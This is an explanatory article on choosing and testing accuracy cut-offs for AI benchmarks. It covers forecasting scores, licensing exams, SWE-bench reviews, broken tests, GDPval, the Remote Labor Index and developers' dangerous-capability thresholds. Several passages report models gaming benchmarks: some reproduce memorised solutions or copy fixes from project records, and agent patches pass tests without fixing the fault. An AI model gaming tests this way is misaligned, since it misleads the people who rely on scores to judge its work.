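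The type of task made more difference than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved, so task selection may account for some of the rise since March, or may hide some of the agents' improvement.

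## How is the cut-off on a benchmark chosen and tested?

Calculating break-even accuracy requires figures for the gain from a success and the loss from a failure. Those figures are often unavailable, so people may instead base the cut-off on past experience, the error of an existing method, expert judgement or human performance on the same tasks. Showing that a system has really reached the cut-off can then take hundreds of test cases.

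### The 60% rule in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have used a cut-off of 60% for decades. Their measure, the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC), shows how well a forecast map predicts departures from the normal climate. At each point on the map, they subtract the climate average from the forecast to get f, and from the observed weather to get o. Then

ACC = average(f × o) / √(average(f²) × average(o²))

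A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that bears no relation to the weather scores zero.

One reference point is an anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) of 50%, below which a forecast is worse than the climate average for the date. This assumes that the forecast and observed departures from the climate average vary equally widely. If both have an average square of S, the forecast's average squared error is 2S(1 − ACC). Always forecasting the climate average gives an average squared error of S, which equals the forecast's error when the ACC is 50%.

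The cut-off that forecasters use is higher, and it comes from experience. According to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015), forecasts show skill at predicting the largest weather patterns for as many days ahead as the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) stays above 60%. Below that level, according to ECMWF's current user guide, the predicted positions of large weather systems no longer have value for forecasting. At 60%, the squared error is 20% lower than that of the climate average, if the forecast and observed anomalies vary equally. The cut-off also converts a score into a number of days, and ECMWF's report on the 2001–2002 forecasts charts how many days ahead the average score stayed above 60%.

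The rule suits one purpose, placing large weather systems, so a farmer who wants to know whether it will rain on one field needs a different measure. The ACC can also overrate a forecast that has the right pattern but the wrong size. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* shows that the square of the ACC measures potential skill, not actual skill. At the cut-off, the square is 36%, the reduction in squared error that a forecaster could achieve by correcting the forecast's biases, compared with the 20% above. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian research centre, distinguishes a forecast's quality from its value, which depends on whether it helps someone make a better decision.

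### As good as an experiment

A cut-off can also be based on the error of the method that a new one would replace. In the CASP contest, held every two years, teams predict the shapes of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score is the average of the percentages of the protein's building blocks that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their experimental positions. If the four percentages are 70%, 92%, 99% and 100%, the score is about 90.

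The organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable with experiment, because experimental structures contain errors too, and two laboratories can get slightly different structures for the same protein. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4.

The same reasoning applies to any benchmark whose answer key comes from fallible people. Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 90.5% of the questions. If a company uses one expert's answers as the key and sets the cut-off at 95%, it will probably reject a system as accurate as that expert. Even a perfect system would score about 95%.

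A score comparable with experiment is enough only for uses where the experiment itself is good enough. CASP's main score measures the position of a protein's backbone, but a drug designer also needs to know where the side chains are. For other uses, a cut-off of 90 is stricter than necessary. For example, a prediction that scores well below 90 can help a laboratory interpret its X-ray data.

### The barely competent candidate

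Licensing exams in medicine and nursing often set their pass mark with a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experienced practitioners imagines a candidate who is only just competent enough to hold the licence. For each question, every panel member estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. If the average estimates for three questions are 90%, 60% and 45%, the candidate should get 1.95 of them right on average, so the pass mark is 65%. On many panels, the members then see each other's estimates, and sometimes real candidates' results, and revise their own estimates.

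Unlike a fixed pass mark, one based on a panel's estimates falls when the questions get harder, so the standard of competence stays the same. Benchmark designers could set a cut-off this way before anyone has tested a system on the benchmark. The result depends on the panel, though. If five members' estimates imply pass marks of 58%, 61%, 65%, 68% and 73%, the average is 65% with a standard error of 2.6 points, and another panel could easily have settled on 62% or 68%.

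The method also relies on the clinical training that people with a given score usually have. Someone who answers 65% of the questions correctly has normally also spent years training with patients, which the licence requires separately. A language model with the same score has had no such training, so reaching the pass mark doesn't show that it is competent to practise.

### Which humans, under what conditions?

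Many benchmarks report a human baseline, the measured performance of people of stated skill on the same tasks. Baselines from different groups of people can differ more than the scores of successive AI models. On GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices, people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the subject scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they could search the web and averaged more than half an hour per question. A system that scored 50% would do better than the people from other fields and worse than those trained in the subject.

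A fair comparison also depends on how much time people have, which tools they can use, how much they earn for a correct answer and how well they know the material. The material was new to METR's testers. Working together can also raise the human baseline. If five people are each right 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 76% of the time.

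For a threshold of usefulness, the right baseline is what people would fall back on without the system, working as they normally do. If they already use an AI tool, the baseline should include it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that when performance has several measures, one must also choose whether the system has to beat people on all of them or only on one. A system that finds more tumours than a radiologist but raises more false alarms would pass only if beating people on one measure is enough.

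### Workers as judges of AI output

A large MIT study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), combines expert judgement with a comparison to human work. The researchers asked people to rate AI output on tasks from their own occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, keeping the 11,768 of 18,786 on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task in about 150 words, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered these in up to 700 words.

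The raters lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each saw five models' answers to the same example, without knowing that AI had written them, and rated them by how a hypothetical manager would judge them.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of answers at this level or above |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful, needs substantial or complete rework | – |
| 4–6 | Useful after edits | – |
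| 7 | Minimally sufficient without edits | 60% |
| 8 | Average quality without edits | About half |
| 9 | Superior quality without edits | Just over a quarter |

The main measure counts a rating of 7 or more as a success. An answer that needs only minor edits therefore counts as a failure, even though it might save a worker most of the time the task takes.

Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that the success rate fell by only six or seven percentage points when a task was ten times as long. Raising the standard by one step, from minimally sufficient to average quality, lowered the success rate by about ten points. Because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in the standard greatly changes the length of task a model can handle. In the first version of the study, the estimated task length at which leading models of mid-2024 succeeded half the time was three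 hours at the minimally sufficient level, but only about nine minutes at average quality. A time horizon therefore means little unless the quality standard is stated with it.

The first version is dated March 2026. The July version has over three times as many ratings.

| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Ratings | Over 17,000 | 60,845 |
| Success in the second quarter of 2024 | About 50% on tasks of 3–4 hours | About 60% on tasks of 1.5 hours |
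| Success on the same tasks in the third quarter of 2025 | About 65% | Above 70% |
| Time for the failure rate to halve | 2.4–3.2 years | 2.2–2.8 years |
| Projection for most text-based tasks | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

The new projection is higher mostly because it is for a year later. At the first version's pace, one more year would have raised 80–95% to roughly 85–96%.

Both projections extend a fitted curve,

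log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log₁₀T + δR

where T is the length of the task, R is the model's release date, and α, β and δ are numbers estimated from the ratings. Each year of progress adds the same amount, δ, to the right-hand side, so gains in the success rate shrink as it approaches 100%. An improvement that raises success from 50% to 60% raises it from 90% only to 93%, and going from 90% to 99% takes as long as going from 50% to 92%. A user who needs 99% therefore has to wait years longer than one who needs 90%. Mertens and colleagues regard the projections as upper bounds, because they assume that progress continues at its recent pace. They also warn that other curves could give quite different dates for success rates near 100%.

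Mertens told Murray that the success rates are not the shares of tasks that companies can or should automate today. The examples contained all the information needed, while in a real job someone has to find it. The raters estimated the task lengths rather than timing them. There were about as many ratings as answers, so nearly every verdict rests on one person's judgement. Raters could also miss mistakes and count a wrong answer as a success.

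### The same notes under two standards

A change in a reviewer's instructions can decide whether a system passes, even when the outputs and the reviewer stay the same. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) showed this in *One note in three*, a study of AI scribes, which are software that turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none involving a real patient, through three commercial products, which produced 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors and kept the 5,898 it considered important enough. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements.

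The reviewers confirmed 618 errors, and 31% of the notes contained at least one. For example, two products recorded physical examination results for consultations held by telephone.

Fox and colleagues then had one of the models review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 possible errors, and changed only the instruction. The first instruction had told the model to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The new one told it to uphold the error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

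| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict about what counts as an error | 9% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict about what counts as an error | 18% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient about what counts as an error | 79% | 97% |

A hospital that would accept errors in up to half of the notes would approve the scribes based on the first row and reject them based on the other two. The instruction also affected how the products compared. Under the strict instruction, the share of possible errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient one, it was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worst products swapped ranks.

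There is no independent standard for what counts as an error, so neither 28% nor 97% is the true rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 possible errors that the strict reviewers had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 genuine. This suggests that clinicians' own standard is closer to the lenient one. But the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged.

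Reviewing notes written by people in the same way would show how much of the error rate comes from the review standard. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. A hospital that knew only the 31% figure might have rejected a product whose error rate was 11 points higher than its own doctors'. Fox and colleagues' census included no notes written by people, so it cannot show whether the AI scribes did better or worse than people would have.

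### How many test cases does it take?

Even after the cut-off is set, a system's score depends partly on which cases happen to be in the test. If a system gets 97 of 100 test cases right, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 91.5% to 99.4%. The shop in the earlier example needs 93.75% accuracy to send replies unread, and a system with exactly that accuracy would get 97 or more of 100 right about 12% of the time. With 970 correct out of 1,000, the interval is about 95.7% to 98.0%, entirely above the cut-off.

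High cut-offs take more cases. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds more than 99% of the time, a tester can look for a run of successes that a system at exactly 99% would achieve less than 5% of the time. The number of cases, n, must satisfy

0.99ⁿ < 0.05

and the smallest such number is 299. As a rule of thumb, the tester needs about 3/(1 − p*) successes in a row, where p* is the cut-off. The table also gives the numbers for tests that allow one or two failures.

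| Cut-off | Cases with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A test that allows no failures rejects many good systems, as the earlier 145-case test for a 98% threshold showed. A developer with a good system therefore benefits from a longer test that allows some failures.

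Repeated testing creates the opposite problem. If a developer puts ten versions through separate tests, and each is exactly at the cut-off, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes by luck. The developer should use one set of cases to choose a version and a fresh set to test that version.

These numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. A tester learns less from ten questions about one contract, or several errors in one medical note, than from the same number drawn from different documents. Of the 5,898 possible errors in the scribe census, the reviewers upheld 10.5%. If all the possible errors were independent, the interval would run from 9.7% to 11.3%. Fox and colleagues put it at 8.9% to 12.1%, because many of the possible errors came from the same consultations. That interval is about twice as wide, so the 5,898 possible errors provided only as much information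 as about 1,400 independent cases.

A human baseline has a margin of error too. If a system gets 90 of 100 cases right and people get 85 of another 100, the difference is five points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +14. Giving people and the system the same cases usually narrows the interval, because some cases are hard for both.

Confidence intervals account only for chance variation. In the scribe census, the interval for the share of flagged notes was 20.5% to 36.6% under the strict instruction and 91.4% to 98.6% under the lenient one. The first interval alone would not have shown how much the result depended on the instruction.

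### The choices that the EU AI Act leaves open

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", which refers to how well a system does the job it was designed for, not only the percentage of correct answers. In most cases, the developer may assess its own compliance if it documents the assessment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four value judgements that the developer has to make, again using melanoma detection as their example.

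The developer first chooses a measure, which determines how much each kind of error counts. The measure could, for example, multiply the penalty for a missed cancer by some factor. But choosing a factor assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the cost of unnecessary examinations, and some ethicists reject that assumption.

The second judgement is whether to combine several measures into one score. A combined score makes it easier to set a single cut-off, but harder for an outsider to see when a system does well on false alarms and badly on missed cancers. Reporting the measures separately avoids this problem, but each measure then needs its own cut-off.

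The developer must also decide which patients the test should represent. A test set can have the right proportions of men and women and of light and dark skin, yet include hardly any women with dark skin. When the data include several photographs of the same patient, keeping them all in either the training set or the test set gives a better idea of how the system will do on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the types of image.

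The last step is to set the cut-off. It can be lower than a dermatologist's accuracy if the software only supplements a general practitioner, as in the earlier example. It may need to be higher if patients would find it harder to challenge a decision by software than one by a doctor. If the procedure is new, there is nothing to compare it with, and the developer has to decide directly how much harm is acceptable.

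European standards bodies are drafting a standard on accuracy and robustness to help developers comply with the Act. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and document accuracy, but not what level is high enough. The Act requires developers to report accuracy for the groups of people affected, which can take a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that software finds more than 95% of melanomas in men and in women, in each of three age bands, a developer would need at least 59 confirmed melanomas in each of the six groups, or 354 in all. The software would have to detect every one of them.

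## Why do benchmark scores and usefulness at work come apart?

A large enough test can show that a system passes a cut-off on a benchmark. But the system may be less useful at work than its score suggests if an employer has different tasks and a stricter standard for accepting work. The employer may also give the system better tools and a chance to correct its mistakes, which can make it more useful than the score suggests.

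### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

On SWE-bench Verified, an AI agent receives a description of a real fault in open-source software and changes the code to fix it. Hidden tests determine the score by checking whether the change fixes the fault and whether it breaks anything else. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

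In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 agent-written patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and those three supply 95 of its 500 problems.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

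The adjusted figure is more useful to a company comparing an agent with a programmer whose work the same people would review, while the unadjusted one is more useful to a maintainer who wants to know how many patches she can accept unchanged. The adjustment is rough because the human acceptance rate was estimated from 47 patches and could be anywhere between about 54% and 80%. A model's 34% could therefore become anything from 43% to 63%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

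The main reason maintainers gave for each rejection was that the patch did not fix the fault, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards. The consequences of these problems differ greatly. A reviewer can deal with poor style in a few comments, but anyone who relies on the tests alone will not notice when a patch passes them without fixing the fault.

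Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't do what they were meant to do. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate rose little, though many of its failures now involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models.

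The choice of judge also changes the time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Most of the benchmark's problems are short, so both figures involve some extrapolation.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only the models that led the benchmark when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

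METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer normally revises a patch after comments. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations have since replaced. The reviewers worked without the automatic checks they normally have, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

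### Good on average, bad where it is used most

A benchmark contains one mix of tasks and every workplace has another. According to Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a system does worse at work than on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst. If wᵢ is the share of a workplace's tasks that belong to category i, and pᵢ is the success rate in that category, then the success rate at work is

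p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The invented figures below apply this to two help desks that consider the same system.

| Type of message | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share at desk A | Share at desk B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order tracking | 95% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Returns | 90% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Disputed refunds | 55% | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| All messages | – | 85.5% correct | 92.3% correct | 73.5% correct |

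If the break-even accuracy is 81.5%, as in the earlier help-desk example, both desks would adopt the system based on its benchmark score of 85.5%. Desk A would gain, but desk B would lose. If desk B used the system only for tracking and returns, which make up half of its messages, it would be right on 92% of them. Desk B can't work this out from the overall score, which is why Gans argues that developers should report results by category.

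Often the categories themselves are unknown, because a system can answer one question well and a similar-looking one badly. An earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out when to adopt a system in that case. It places all tasks along a line, with similar ones close together. The system knows the right answer at scattered points, on average λ per unit of length, and estimates the answers in between. Its error tends to be largest midway between known points.

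The average gap has length 1/λ. But long gaps cover more of the line, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall into one, and the gap containing it has an average length of 2/λ. The paper compares this with a bridge made of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the long spans, so the average over the walk is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark that tests each span once would weight long and short spans equally, making the bridge look safer than it feels to someone crossing it.

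Within a gap of length X, the average squared error is X/6. Over all tasks it is therefore

(1/6) × (2/λ) = 1/(3λ)

The user's tolerance for error, q, is the extra value of a perfect answer over the fallback, divided by the cost of each unit of squared error. The system is worth using when its average error is no greater than that tolerance:

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Like break-even accuracy, this condition compares a gain with a loss. If mistakes do twice as much damage, q halves and the system has to know twice as many points to be worth using. Easier checking raises q, so a system can have more gaps in its knowledge and still be worth using.

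The condition assumes that the known points lie at random with the same density everywhere, that tasks arrive evenly along the line, and that harm grows in proportion to squared error. In real systems, knowledge is far denser in some subjects than in others, and λ can't be measured directly. An employer can therefore use the formula as a guide to what moves the threshold, but not to calculate one.

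It also assumes that the user can't tell which answers are risky. A user who could see the likely error on each task would use the system only where that error was below q, and would gain something however uneven the system's performance was. The paper's formulas imply that when a user who can't see the likely error breaks even, one who can gains about a third as much as they would from a system that never errs.

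Adding knowledge doesn't remove the unevenness. Doubling the number of supports shortens the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a very capable new model that still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, although simple errors are no longer the main problem.

### Faults in the tests themselves

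A score can also mislead because the marking is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a working fix with any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other faults.

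About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If their tests reject every valid fix by someone who hasn't seen the tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so the tests may have caused most of the slowdown.

Other scores were too high because the problems and their solutions are public, and models had been trained on some of them. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description did not, and the model's written reasoning reproduced that setting from the software's later release notes. Models don't have this advantage when they work on a company's private code.

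The audit also matters for METR's maintainer study, which assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. A small check found valid patches among the failures for only one of 27 problems. If over-strict tests reject good patches more often than that, the true gap between the score and the maintainers' verdicts is smaller than 24 points.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 of the tasks as broken, and human engineers classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

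Some of these faults, such as overly strict tests and misleading descriptions, cause good work to fail, while tests that cover too little of the requested feature let bad work pass. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes every sound task still has to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. Some of those passes may be due to lax tests or copying. According to The Decoder, the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

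Strict tests lower the score of a model that solves a problem in an unexpected way, and leaked answers raise the score of a model that has memorised them. The size and even the direction of the error can therefore differ between two models with the same score, so a buyer can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

### Tests built from paid work

In two newer benchmarks, people judge complete pieces of professional work. One of them, OpenAI's GDPval, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Professionals write tasks based on their own jobs, and experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's. The news site CoinGeek reported that at the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47% of the comparisons on 220 tasks, and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. In updated results, the best model won or tied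 about 74%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, GDPval-AA v2, on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same in July. These scores compare the models with each other, so they don't provide a newer figure for how often AI matches a professional.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers completed for clients, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and sound effects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

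| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Freelancers on the platform Upwork |
| A success | An expert rates the AI's work as good as or better than a professional's | The AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client |
| Best result at launch | 47% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 did more than 20 times as well on GDPval as on RLI, although both tests compare its work with a professional's. This is most likely because the tests involve different kinds of work. Many GDPval tasks call for documents, spreadsheets or slides, which a language model can produce largely as text and code. Many RLI projects require design, video or engineering software and a set of files that are consistent with one another. In Scale Labs' analysis of the early failures, 46% involved poor quality, 36% incomplete work,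 18% unusable or wrong files and 15% inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way.

Project length probably explains less of the gap than one might expect. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the median RLI project took a person 11.5 hours, but that models were at least as successful on longer projects as on shorter ones. Models still could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, yet they finished in minutes some design and coding jobs that take a person hours. A time horizon is therefore of little use for this mix of work.

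RLI scores have since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 had the best result in July 2026, at 15.8%. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to the Dutch site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3%, about one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to clients, physical labour or months of follow-up, so 41.3% is not the share of all remote work that AI can do.

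Whether a success rate is high enough depends on the price of the job. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If an attempt used the whole budget and checking the work were free, the break-even success rate would be 75% for a project at the median price of $200, but only 24% for one at the average price of about $633. A success rate of 41.3% would therefore be high enough for the $633 project but too low for the $200 one.

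Checking the work takes effort, though, and can require professional skill. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. A client who opened only the picture would have been satisfied. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and set its strictness so that its ratings matched those of human evaluators on older models, but its ratings of newer models were far too high.

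| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models used to set the judge | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a client choose between two models. But a client who used it to decide whether either model was good enough could easily be wrong.

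Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average. Models could earn partial marks on a task, so this is not a success rate. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's own index of benchmark results. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Hong and colleagues think benchmarks overstate ability at work partly because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test.

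### When the score is too low

A model can also score poorly because the test set-up fails to bring out what it can do. Researchers call this under-elicitation. Buntz (2026) describes an extreme case in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software. It scored 99.9% with an adapter, made for OpenAI's models, that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls.

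The standard software gives a fairer comparison between developers because they all use it. For a company deciding whether to use Astra on a similar task, the score from the set-up most like its own is a better guide.

Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index may have the same cause. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. For its July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model at least $50, up to 24 hours, and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. This improved the results, which suggests that the earlier scores understated what a well-equipped agent could do. But the models and the equipment changed at the same time, so the increase from 2.5% to 15.8% doesn't show how much each contributed.

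Feedback from a person can have a similar effect. In the earlier one-hour task, an attempt took 2 minutes and a check took 10. Suppose the checker accepts 40% of first attempts, and the agent fixes half of the rest after one round of comments. The acceptance rate rises to 70%, and the average time per task falls from 48 minutes to about 37. Comments help more than just trying again because they raise the agent's chance of success on a task it has just failed. Less time would be saved if writing the comments took longer than the check itself.

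We don't know how much feedback would have raised acceptance in the maintainer study, but the maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. When METR counted every patch that was more than 80% of the way there as a success, the unadjusted gap between the test scores and the maintainers' verdicts fell from 35 points to 24. About a third of the gap therefore consisted of near misses, which a round of comments might well have fixed, while the rest needed more work.

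The Remote Labor Index also counts a project as a failure if it needs only some repair. If a freelancer can repair a failed project in three hours, and doing the whole job would have taken 11.5, using the failed project still saves 8.5 hours, minus the time spent checking it. An employer who plans to have people finish the work therefore needs to measure repair time as well.

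## How do AI developers judge when a dangerous capability has become usable?

An AI developer has to decide whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid before anyone has used it to do so. It can't test this directly by letting people try, so the leading developers rely on the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. These thresholds have proved difficult to apply because it is much easier to show that a weak model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that a strong one has it.

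### One threshold, from threat to safeguards

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-1, shows how a worry becomes a decision.

Developers begin work on a threshold with a threat scenario. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might contribute to it, or start from models' abilities and ask how someone might misuse them. They then identify the tasks in which a model's help would matter. Frontier AI frameworks concentrate on severe harms that are credible, hard to reverse, and not already just as easy to cause with existing tools.

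In the CB-1 scenario, people with a basic technical education obtain a weapon that would normally be beyond them. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for this scenario if it can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

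Because Anthropic can't measure that directly, it relies partly on proxy tests, such as questions about biology that a capable adviser would be able to answer. A sensible cut-off is the lowest score that a model with the dangerous ability could plausibly get, so a true success rate below that rules the ability out. If the cut-off is 60%, a model that answers 55 of 100 questions correctly has not clearly failed, because its true success rate could be as high as about 65%. The high end of the margin of error has to be below the cut-off, whereas the shop that sends unread replies wants the low end to be above its cut-off.

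Anthropic does not use a fixed test score to decide whether a model has reached CB-1. In 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance and began requiring an argument that a model is far enough from each threshold, because predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious.

Models also improve between assessments, so developers need a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and it dropped the figure because the science of evaluation could not support a precise one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which a model should trigger if it might reach the dangerous level before its next assessment. If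 the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months and assessments are six months apart, it more than triples between assessments. A developer worried about 40-hour tasks would then have to set the alert at about 13 hours.

The safeguards for CB-1 include classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), continual searches for ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model without these safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes its position by February 2026 as a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a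 strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either.

### Why the burden of proof is reversed

Proxy test results can be ambiguous because the tests are easier than the abilities they stand in for. For example, a model must know a lot of biology to coach a beginner through laboratory work, but it can have that knowledge and still coach poorly. Failing a proxy test is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, while passing is only weak evidence that the model has it.

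In a hypothetical case, a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and models with the ability pass the test 98% of the time. How much the tester learns from the result depends on how often models without the ability also pass.

| Models without the ability that pass | Chance of the ability after a fail | Chance of the ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 18% |
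| 95% | 4% | 10% |

In the first row, a fail almost rules out a usable capability, but a pass doesn't establish one. In the second row, the test is saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes, so the tester learns almost nothing from a pass.

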